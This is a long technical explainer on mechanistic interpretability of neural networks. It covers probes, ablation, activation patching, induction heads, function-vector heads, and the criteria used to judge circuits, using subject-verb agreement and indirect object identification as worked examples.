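# Identifying recurring mid-level mechanisms in trained models without a complete circuit account

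## What can be measured and changed inside a trained network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples. The people who train a network choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the resulting computation, and the weights are not labelled with what they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what that computation is by examining and altering the network's internals.

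Accounts of a network vary in detail. A purely behavioural account lists which inputs lead to which outputs, while a complete low-level account gives the arithmetic weight by weight, which is exact but unreadable for a model with billions of weights. An account of a mid-level mechanism falls between these. It describes a causal process in terms of the quantities the process computes and uses, and leaves open which parts of the network carry it out. For example, a network might compute whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and later use the result to choose the verb. Testing such an account requires measuring and changing things inside the network, and only some measurements and changes are possible.

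### From text to scores

Most of this work now concerns the transformer, the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should favour "are" over "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Linguists call this rule subject-verb agreement, and a noun like "cabinet", whose number differs from the subject's, an attractor. *Under the Hood* (2018), a study of an older kind of language model called the recurrent network, lists three requirements of the task: detecting the subject's number, storing it across the intervening words, and matching nouns to verbs.

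The model begins by replacing each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation as a sum. At position $i$, after $L$ layers,

$$x^{L}_i = x^{0}_i + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h}\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}_i + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}_i\Big)$$

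where $x^0_i$ is the vector for the token itself, $\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}_i$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $l$ adds, and $\mathrm{MLP}^l_i$ is what that layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds.

Attention heads move information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights sum to one. The head then adds

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

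to the stream at $i$. Separate parts of the head govern the two factors. Its query-key matrix fixes the $a_{ij}$, which is to say where the head attends, and its output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ fixes what it copies from there. In the example prompt, a head working at "cabinet" (the last position, where the model makes its prediction) might put most of its weight on "keys" and copy across nothing but the fact that the word is plural.

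An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons multiplies the stream by an input vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds an output vector to the stream, scaled by the function's result. Ferrando and colleagues present neurons as pattern detectors because the input vector determines what a neuron responds to and the output vector determines what it contributes. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports such a neuron for verb agreement. When its activation is negative, it pushes the output towards singular verb forms and away from plural ones. When researchers say that heads and neurons "read" from the stream and "write" to it, they mean multiplication and addition. Heads, neurons and MLP layers are all components, which are parts of the network that a researcher can measure or alter separately.

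After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 3, the model gives "are" about twenty times the probability ($e^3 \approx 20$). Agreement experiments usually measure this logit difference. Because the stream is a sum and the final matrix is linear, the difference splits into one contribution per component, up to a rescaling step that depends on the whole stream. The split counts only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may add nothing directly to either verb's score and still determine which verb scores higher, if a neuron in layer 10 depends on what the head wrote.

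### Features, and why neurons are awkward units

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations (the values that its internal vectors take on a given input). One possible feature is "the subject is plural". Some neurons represent nearly one feature each, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They could find no subtle property that these share. Polysemantic neurons make connections harder to trace, because a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to twenty-five links between features.

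The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Each neuron then helps represent several features, which does little harm as long as those features rarely occur together.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still classify superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because other researchers have found polysemantic neurons in networks that had enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Whatever causes polysemanticity, a trained network does not come divided into meaningful units. Researchers have to choose units, such as heads, neurons or directions, and their findings depend on that choice.

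### Reading an activation with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. To find out whether the subject's number is available at the last position, one runs the network on many sentences with singular and plural subjects, records the residual stream $h$ there after some layer, and fits

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

to predict singular or plural. Then comes the vector at "cabinet". If the probe reliably returns "plural" on prompts like this one, it can hardly be going by the word at that position, which is singular. Some earlier layer must have moved information about "keys" there.

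A probe's success is evidence of correlation. Barez and colleagues list the ways it can mislead: the probe may have picked up a different property that tends to accompany number, a flexible enough probe can fit noise, and the later layers may never use the information. One partial check, which they credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. A probe's failure also proves little, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for that probe.

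A probe becomes more interesting when a researcher uses it to change something. If $w$ is the direction that the probe found, one can delete it from the activation,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

let the network carry on from $\tilde{h}$, and see whether the verb suffers. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports a striking result from intervening on a linear encoding of number in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. BERT's verb forms were 91 per cent correct before the intervention and up to 85 per cent incorrect after it. Mere damage should have left the error rate near one half, as there are only two forms to choose between. An error rate of 85 per cent means that the network mostly produced the verb for the opposite number, so it was using the encoding. "Determined", in the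 title, may still be a little strong. As Barez and colleagues caution, a direction that controls a behaviour need not be the only place where the network represents the property.

### Removing a component

Ablation means taking away a component's contribution and watching the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the general form of the measurement, the indirect effect:

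$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V = v \mid x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $m$ is the measure (say, the logit difference between "are" and "is"), $v$ is the value component $V$ takes without intervention, and $v'$ is the value the experimenter replaces it with. The "do" marks a value the experimenter sets. Common choices for $v'$ are zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on another input. The choice affects which components turn out to matter.

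If ablating a head during "The keys to the cabinet" takes the logit difference from 3 to 0, then the head was necessary for the preference on that prompt, given everything else the network was doing. Effects in practice are often small, which can also be useful. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) proposes that in Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, head 7 in layer 13 carries the subject's grammatical number to the position where the verb is predicted. It also tests whether attention matters at the subject itself, by replacing what the heads there copy from that same position with its dataset average. The agreement gap, a measure of the model's preference for the correct verb, fell from +3.48 to +3.43. That is a decent reason to leave those contributions out of the account, at least for the kind of sentences tested.

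Ablation can wrongly implicate a component in a task or miss one that matters. A head that marks a sentence as English for later layers might be necessary for choosing "are", and for nearly everything else, without having anything to do with grammatical number. Setting an activation to zero can also put the network into a state it never enters in ordinary use, so a drop in performance may only reflect that disruption. An important component can also look dispensable because another compensates for its loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses these backup heads and cites an estimate that they compensate for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so an ablation would show only the remaining 0.3.

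### Swapping in an activation from another run

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the network with the corresponding activation from a run on a different prompt. The two prompts should differ in only one respect. For agreement, a natural pair is "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". The experimenter runs the network on the "key" prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the "keys" prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single head at the last position, with the saved value. The logit difference usually falls between its values in the two unpatched runs. The experimenter then repeats the procedure for the next head.

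Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activation patching to ablation in most situations because it holds fixed whatever the prompts share. For example, if two English sentences about a cabinet differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, patching an activation from one into the other changes only the subject's number.

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* patched the residual stream in this way and found that a patch at the subject noun in early layers changes the predicted verb to match the patched-in number. For a pair like "key" and "keys", this is almost guaranteed at the very start of the network, because overwriting the one position that differs amounts to changing the word. The depth at which patching stops working at the noun and starts working at the last position is more informative. Patching the heads at the last position one by one then pointed to a single head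 that writes the subject's number along one direction, and later neurons read it from that direction.

The result of a patching experiment depends on which run receives the patch. Suppose we want to explain why a model prefers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Copying an activation from the "keys" run into the "key" run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore "are", which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Copying from the "key" run into the "keys" run tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep "are", which they call noising. If two heads both carry the plural signal and either is enough, noising one changes nothing, while denoising either restores "are". If a later neuron instead responds only when both heads supply the signal, noising either head breaks the behaviour, while denoising only one has no effect. A researcher who ran the experiment in only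 one direction could therefore miss both heads.

"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A late component receives the results of the earlier computation, so restoring that component alone can restore the verb without showing how the network found the subject.

Patching results are established only for the prompts that produced them. Comparing "key" with "keys" cannot reveal the mechanism that makes the network expect a verb at all, because both prompts engage it equally. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the network will lower the logit of whichever verb was ahead, which can look like a partial restoration of the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, therefore calls evidence strong only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves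 it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search.

Researchers can also compare patching effects. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) patches every attention head in turn on agreement prompts, arranges the effects in a grid by layer and head, and correlates the grids for different languages within the same model. A high correlation would mean that the same heads matter in both languages, though they might not do the same thing in each.

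### The aim of tracing everything

Much of the field's ambition goes back to *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers treated single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study, and spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. They set out three claims, and called them speculative:

1. **Features** are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
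2. **Circuits** are what features form when weights connect them, and they are equally open to rigorous study.
3. **Universality**: analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

A circuit here is a part of the network's graph consisting of some features and the weights between them. In later work on language models, the word usually means a subset of components and connections that researchers claim performs a given task. Algorithms now search for such subsets.

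The best example in *Zoom In* is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves at different orientations. Olah and colleagues could read from the weights how the network builds these detectors from simpler ones, and could set weights by hand that closely mimic them. This demanding standard fits their view that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. The standard is hard to extend because the network doesn't always keep features in separate neurons. For example, one layer has a clean car detector that responds to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

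They had much less evidence for universality, and called it "anecdotal". Curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture had appeared in four image architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They pointed out that a correlation between neurons in two networks is weak evidence that the neurons detect the same feature, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would also correlate. A convincing case would show that many models have the same features, connected by the same pattern of weights.

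Later evidence supports some of these claims better than others. Barez and colleagues report good support for the view that networks represent many features as directions, but also substantial counterexamples to the view that they represent all features this way. They find more support for weak universality, in which models converge on similar algorithms, than for strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge. Nobody has a complete account of a large language model, and researchers disagree about whether one is feasible or even needed.

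Olah and colleagues allowed for "in between worlds", in which some lessons transfer between models and others do not. Subject-verb agreement may be an example. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* each describe a single attention head that carries the subject's number to the position where the network chooses the verb. Interventions support both claims, though neither paper traces every neuron. The two heads could implement the same mechanism or only similar ones, and patching within a single model cannot show which. This leaves open how much researchers can establish about a network without tracing all of it, and how much of that carries over to other networks.

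## What counts as a mid-level mechanism

The agreement example, in which a network computes the subject's number and uses it to choose the verb, gives a rough idea of a mid-level mechanism. More exactly, an account describes one if it meets four conditions:

- It names one or more intermediate quantities, which lie causally between the input and the output.
- It states how the network computes each quantity and what the network uses it for.
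- It predicts how the output will change if an experimenter changes one of the quantities.
- It leaves open which components do the work.

For subject-verb agreement, the intermediate quantity is the subject's number, $n$. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to compute $n$ from "keys", not "cabinet", and use it to choose between "is" and "are". If an experimenter sets $n$ to singular while the model processes this phrase, the model should switch to "is". If the verb stays plural, either the account is wrong or the experimenter changed something other than $n$. The account still holds if a second model represents $n$ in a different layer or across forty neurons.

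The condition about interventions makes such an account an explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which has to show what would have happened if things had been different. They also point out that people describe computations at many levels of detail. For example, Adam is a more specific version of stochastic gradient descent, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. "Mid-level" therefore covers a range of descriptions that can differ in how specific they are.

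A feature is less than a mechanism because it specifies a quantity but not what produces it or what depends on it. A circuit can be incomplete in a different way, since a researcher can find a set of heads that restores the correct verb without knowing what information passes between them. A behavioural regularity, such as "the model uses plural verbs with plural subjects", would also be true of a network that had memorised a huge table of sentence openings, although the two networks would respond differently to an intervention on $n$.

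An account of the whole model would have to cover everything the model does. The model's arithmetic is always available and exact, but it is unreadable. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a trace of this arithmetic on a given input the "straightforward explanation", which amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that a complete catalogue of circuits would also fall short, much as a parts list is not a theory of an engine. Kelly wants a "middle-level theory" of what kind of system a language model is. A mid-level mechanism is more modest than such a theory because it concerns one process at a time.

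Some researchers require more than the four conditions. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a strict usage in which a mechanistic explanation must give the complete causal pathway from the model's input to its output. Most early work in the field does not meet this standard. The definition here allows an account to start and stop partway along that pathway, which is a real limitation because it leaves what happens before and after unexplained.

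### Marr's three levels

The idea of a level between behaviour and hardware predates this field. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing system needs analysis at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) defines the computational level by the system's goal, inputs and outputs, and the algorithmic level by the representations and procedures that achieve the goal. A hypothesis at the algorithmic level might be that a language system builds syntax trees by parsing. The implementational level concerns the physical device. Very different devices can carry out the same algorithm, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives examples ranging from mechanical devices to the silicon circuits in mobile phones.

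A mid-level mechanism belongs roughly at the algorithmic level. Authors disagree about what counts as implementation in a neural network. Kelly counts the transformer architecture and the hardware that performs the matrix multiplications, while *Language Model Behavior* (2023) also includes neuron-level rules. A circuit of attention heads is hard to place in either scheme because it is more abstract than a chip but still tied to particular parts of the model. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. It also mentions an older proposal by Newell and Anderson to split the algorithmic level into the algorithms and the cognitive architecture that runs them. That split suits transformers fairly well, with attention heads and MLP layers as the architecture.

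Here, Marr's levels are applied to the trained network, so the "algorithm" is whatever that network computes. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that earlier writers applied the levels to the learning process, using "algorithm" to mean the training procedure.

### The algorithm behind induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known candidate for a mid-level mechanism in language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found them in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Given a text of the form "A B ... A", these models predict "B". Suppose that "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, and "Mrs" appears again later. The algorithm takes three steps and two heads:

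1. **Storing the previous token.** At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the position just before and copies across which token is there. The residual stream at "Dursley" now also contains the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. **Matching.** At the second "Mrs", a head in the second layer forms a query from the current token. It compares the query with keys that it computes from the stored previous tokens. The key at "Dursley" matches, so the head attends there.
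3. **Copying.** The same head copies the token at the attended position into the stream in a form that raises the logit of "Dursley".

The induction head's attention score from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ is high when $t_{j-1} = t_i$, where $t_k$ is the token at position $k$. The head then raises the logit of $t_j$. It sits in the second layer and depends on a previous-token head in the first layer for its keys, so an ordinary one-layer model can't run the algorithm. The rule applies whatever tokens $t_{j-1}$ and $t_j$ are. Elhage and colleagues checked that the heads behave the same way on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

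The algorithm also explains a characteristic error. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used the opening of *Harry Potter* to compare models before and after they acquired induction heads. The later models were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Other networks reach the same result differently. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a "pointer-arithmetic" version, in which the first head, working at the second "Mrs", attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position. The second head adds one to that position and attends to the token there. This works only if the model adds positional information to the residual stream. *Induction heads—illustrated* notes that the pointer version seems to form less easily.

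Whether the two versions are one mechanism or two depends on the level of detail. A fine-grained account of the first version includes the quantity "the token before this one", which the network stores at "Dursley". Deleting that quantity should break the first version's prediction but not the pointer version's, so the mechanisms differ at this level. A coarser account has two quantities, the position after the earlier match and the token at that position, and both versions compute them. If an experimenter redirects the second head's attention to another word, the model should favour that word in both versions.

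The name "induction head" is slightly unfortunate here because it refers to a component, while the mid-level mechanism is the matching and copying that the heads carry out. The account is also incomplete by the strict standard that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, which would also require an explanation of how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it.

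### Attention, ablation and weights as evidence

**Attention pattern.** The quickest test is to show the model a random sequence twice and see where each head attends. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use fifty random tokens followed by the same fifty again. With the positions numbered from 1 to 100, a head's induction score is

$$a_{51,2} + a_{52,3} + \dots + a_{100,51}$$

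where each term is the attention weight from a repeated token to whatever came after that token the first time. They average this over 1,000 sequences and divide by the head's total attention, which puts the score between 0 and 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small models, where a random head would score about 0.011.

The score measures only the matching step, so Olsson and colleagues also require that an induction head raise the logit of the token it attends to. A head can have one property without much of the other. For example, one head in their 13-billion-parameter model, which helps with translation, scored 0.85 for matching and only 0.20 for copying.

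If a head does the copying, removing it (ablation) should impair copying. *Reading Without a Reader* removes the highest-scoring head from each model and compares the damage with that from 24 random heads. Removing the top head did clearly more damage in OPT-125M ($z = 9.57$) and Pythia-160M ($z = 4.25$), but the effect was marginal in Pythia-410M ($z = 2.07$) and weak or absent in the GPT-2 family, even though attention scores were high in every model. Removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

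*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar spread for the five strongest induction heads in each model. Ablating them removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the model's gain from repetition. The effects were smallest in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, which the paper attributes to compensation by other heads. A weak ablation result is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the mechanism.

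Elhage and colleagues also looked for the algorithm in the model's weights, without running the model on any text. Multiplying the matrices along the path from a token, through a head's output-value matrix, to the logits gives a single matrix $M$. An eigenvector of $M$ with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, so mostly positive eigenvalues indicate copying. They applied the same test to the matching step, using the path through the previous-token head. All the induction heads in their model scored near the extreme on both measures. They note that positive eigenvalues show copying "on average" and don't prove it for every token.

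The weights of small models can have a simple structure. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove that, in a simplified setting, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. But Olsson and colleagues could not carry out the weight analysis in models with MLP layers, which include nearly all models in use. The weight test is also specific to one implementation, so a search for previous-token keys would miss a pointer-arithmetic head that the attention test would find.

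### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve at a task using only what is in the prompt, with no change to its weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 models, this difference rose abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. (A nat is a unit of prediction loss. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average.) Induction heads formed in the same period, and one-layer models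 showed neither change.

To go beyond this coincidence, they altered the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the model learns in training, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The change does the previous-token head's job, so the model doesn't need to form one. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small attention-only models, ablating induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

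They had no ablations for their full-scale models and rated their evidence there as correlational. They also noted that training might instead reach a point where heads in different layers begin to work together, so that induction heads and several other mechanisms form at once. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows that the link can be close in a controlled setting, using small models trained on a task where the correct label was in the prompt. Accuracy jumped to 99.99 per cent as the induction heads formed, and removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output lowered it by only 0.01 percentage points.

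A rival account came from experiments on few-shot prompts, which give several worked examples of a task and then a new case. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose outputs encode the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Averaging their outputs over many prompts for one task yields a function vector. Adding this vector while the model processes a prompt with no useful examples can make it perform the task anyway. The heads pass on an operation to apply, not necessarily a token from the prompt.

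Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score and a function-vector (FV) score. For the latter they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt, $\tilde{p}$, so that the examples were useless, and replaced the output of head $a$ with its average $\bar{a}^t$ over correct prompts for task $t$:

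$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the right answer $y$. Taking the top 2 per cent of heads on each score, they found no overlap at all in seven models and 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. The scores nevertheless correlate. In most models, FV heads sit at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse.

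This correlation could confound an ablation study, because removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors (FV heads). Yin and Steinhardt excluded the top 2 per cent of one kind when ablating the other. They replaced the outputs of 1 to 20 per cent of heads with their averages and tested the models on 19 tasks, using 10-example prompts. With the exclusion, in models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating FV heads hurt it a good deal. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds had similar effects.

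The result was the opposite on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads hurt late-token prediction more than ablating FV heads did, though the gap shrank as model size increased. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using one name for two abilities.

The most recent evidence fits this division. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers in a loop. The two modified models rely more on induction heads than the ordinary one does, and these heads eventually matter more than FV heads for predicting later tokens. In all three models, ablating FV heads harms few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads does.

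Induction may still contribute to few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000, but few-shot accuracy starts to rise when the induction heads appear. Many FV heads also begin with high induction scores that later fall, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, though they note that some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training. To test the conjecture, they suggest removing induction heads during training and seeing how FV heads then develop. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) takes the related approach of training models on data where induction cannot predict the correct next token, to study how more abstract kinds of in-context learning emerge.

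The test on random tokens may also separate the two kinds too sharply. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* found that on few-shot prompts the important heads attend to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would, although several of them do not show the induction pattern on random tokens. Some may be matching on a similarity that random tokens lack. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes an intermediate case in models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. The structure resembles induction, but the heads pass on the function "+1" instead of a token. Similar observations in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral suggest that this isn't specific to one model.

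The finding that induction heads exist and continue "A B ... A" with "B" is about as secure as any in the field. The separate claim that they explain in-context learning holds for small attention-only models on one measure, but mostly fails for larger models on few-shot tasks. A mechanism can therefore appear in every model checked and still contribute little to the ability it is best known for.

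### Why describe mechanisms above the components?

The case for working at this level rests on an argument about explanations that carry over from one model to another:

1. Models that do the same thing differ in which components do it.
2. An explanation that carries over to all of them can cite only what does not vary.
3. What does not vary is found above the components.

It follows that an explanation that carries over must be stated above the components.

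The two versions of induction are one example of varying implementation, and *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives others. A behaviour in one model may be absent from another trained on slightly different data, and even high-level findings can depend on the random seed. The main difficulty is telling whether the models themselves differ or only the searches run on them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can reproduce the behaviour of a single network. Two searches of the same model could therefore find different circuits, so finding different circuits in two models does not establish that the models differ.

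An explanation can apply across models and still cite a detail that varies between them, by saying how something else depends on that detail. Explanations in other sciences often carry over this way. For example, a model can use pointer arithmetic only if it has positional information in its residual stream. This holds across models because it includes the detail on which they differ as a condition. Leaving out such details is also a choice about what to explain. As Biderman and colleagues put it, studying a phenomenon across seeds treats whatever is specific to a seed as noise. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how language models handle agreement, but less so for someone who wants to know why one particular model fails.

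Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, formalize the idea that what models have in common lies above the level of their components. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, so no single arrangement of heads is essential to an interpretation. However, a coarse enough description will make any two models look alike. The common ground might instead lie in the training process, which Biderman and colleagues would rather explain because an account of it applies to any model it produces. They also cite evidence that, near the point where an ability first appears, random variation alone can produce models with different internal mechanisms, in which case the mid-level accounts would vary too.

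The argument is therefore good support for looking above the components if the goal is to explain how finished models compute something, not why training made them that way. It doesn't settle how far above them to look. For induction, "each position stores the preceding token" is too specific because it is false of pointer arithmetic, while "the model repeats earlier patterns" is too general to predict what an intervention would do. "The model locates what followed the earlier match and raises its probability" covers both versions, and an experimenter can still test it by changing the location.

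## Circuits and how much they vary

The circuits found in two models may differ because the models differ or only because the searches did. Experiments on a single model help separate these explanations, because the weights stay fixed while the researcher changes the prompts, the search method or the test.

### Three standards for a circuit

A model can be treated as a graph $M$. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge joins two components if the later one reads what the earlier one writes to the residual stream. A circuit $C$ is a subgraph of $M$ that researchers claim is responsible for some behaviour. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) represents $C$ as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each node of $M$ that is in $C$.

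A subgraph can't run alone, since its components take input from the rest of the model. So researchers run the whole model and replace every activation outside the circuit $C$, either with its average or with its value on a corrupted prompt (one altered so that the behaviour no longer applies). Let $m(C)$ be the average score of a model run this way, such as the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Then $m(M)$ is the full model's score, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every activation replaced.

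Most work now judges circuits by three standards from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A circuit is faithful if it scores about as well as the full model. The usual normalised measure is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully corrupted model 1, faithfulness is $(3-1)/(4-1) \approx 0.67$. Dividing 3 by 4 would give 0.75, but this would include the 1 point that the model scores even when fully corrupted. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, which is a poor match to the model because it is so far above 1.

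A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate groups of heads, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough to produce the answer. $C_1$ alone is then perfectly faithful. To catch this, the completeness standard removes the same set of components $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and requires

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every $K$ inside $C$. Removing $C_1$ leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model carries on using $C_2$, so $C_1$ fails.

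Minimality requires every component in the circuit to matter. For each component $v$ there must be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a large difference:

$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

In the example, $C_1$ and $C_2$ together pass, because each head in $C_1$ becomes important once $C_2$ is gone.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues developed these standards while studying GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such prompts, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

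They worked backwards from the output using path patching. This replaces what a head sends along chosen paths with its activation from another prompt, here one with three unrelated names, and so separates the head's direct effect on a later component from effects that pass through other heads. They arrived at the following account:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Two induction heads supply the same information by another route.
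2. At the last position, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass that information on. It steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class, the negative name movers, lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The induction heads unexpectedly pass on a position instead of predicting the next token, so recognising a familiar kind of head is not enough to tell which mechanism it is part of.

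The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's, so Wang and colleagues put its performance at 87 per cent of the model's. They didn't subtract a baseline, though unrelated names should leave little preference to subtract. Every head passed the minimality test, some with an effect of only about 1 per cent. The circuit was weakest on completeness. Random choices of $K$ revealed no serious gap, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original effect. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers running throughout, and the model can't do the task without those layers.

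The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate of wrong preferences from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while with an extra mention of John the rate was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. The prediction also follows from the three-step algorithm, so it would be the same whichever heads carried out the steps.

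A later study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, then performed the same function. This is self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called it the Hydra effect.

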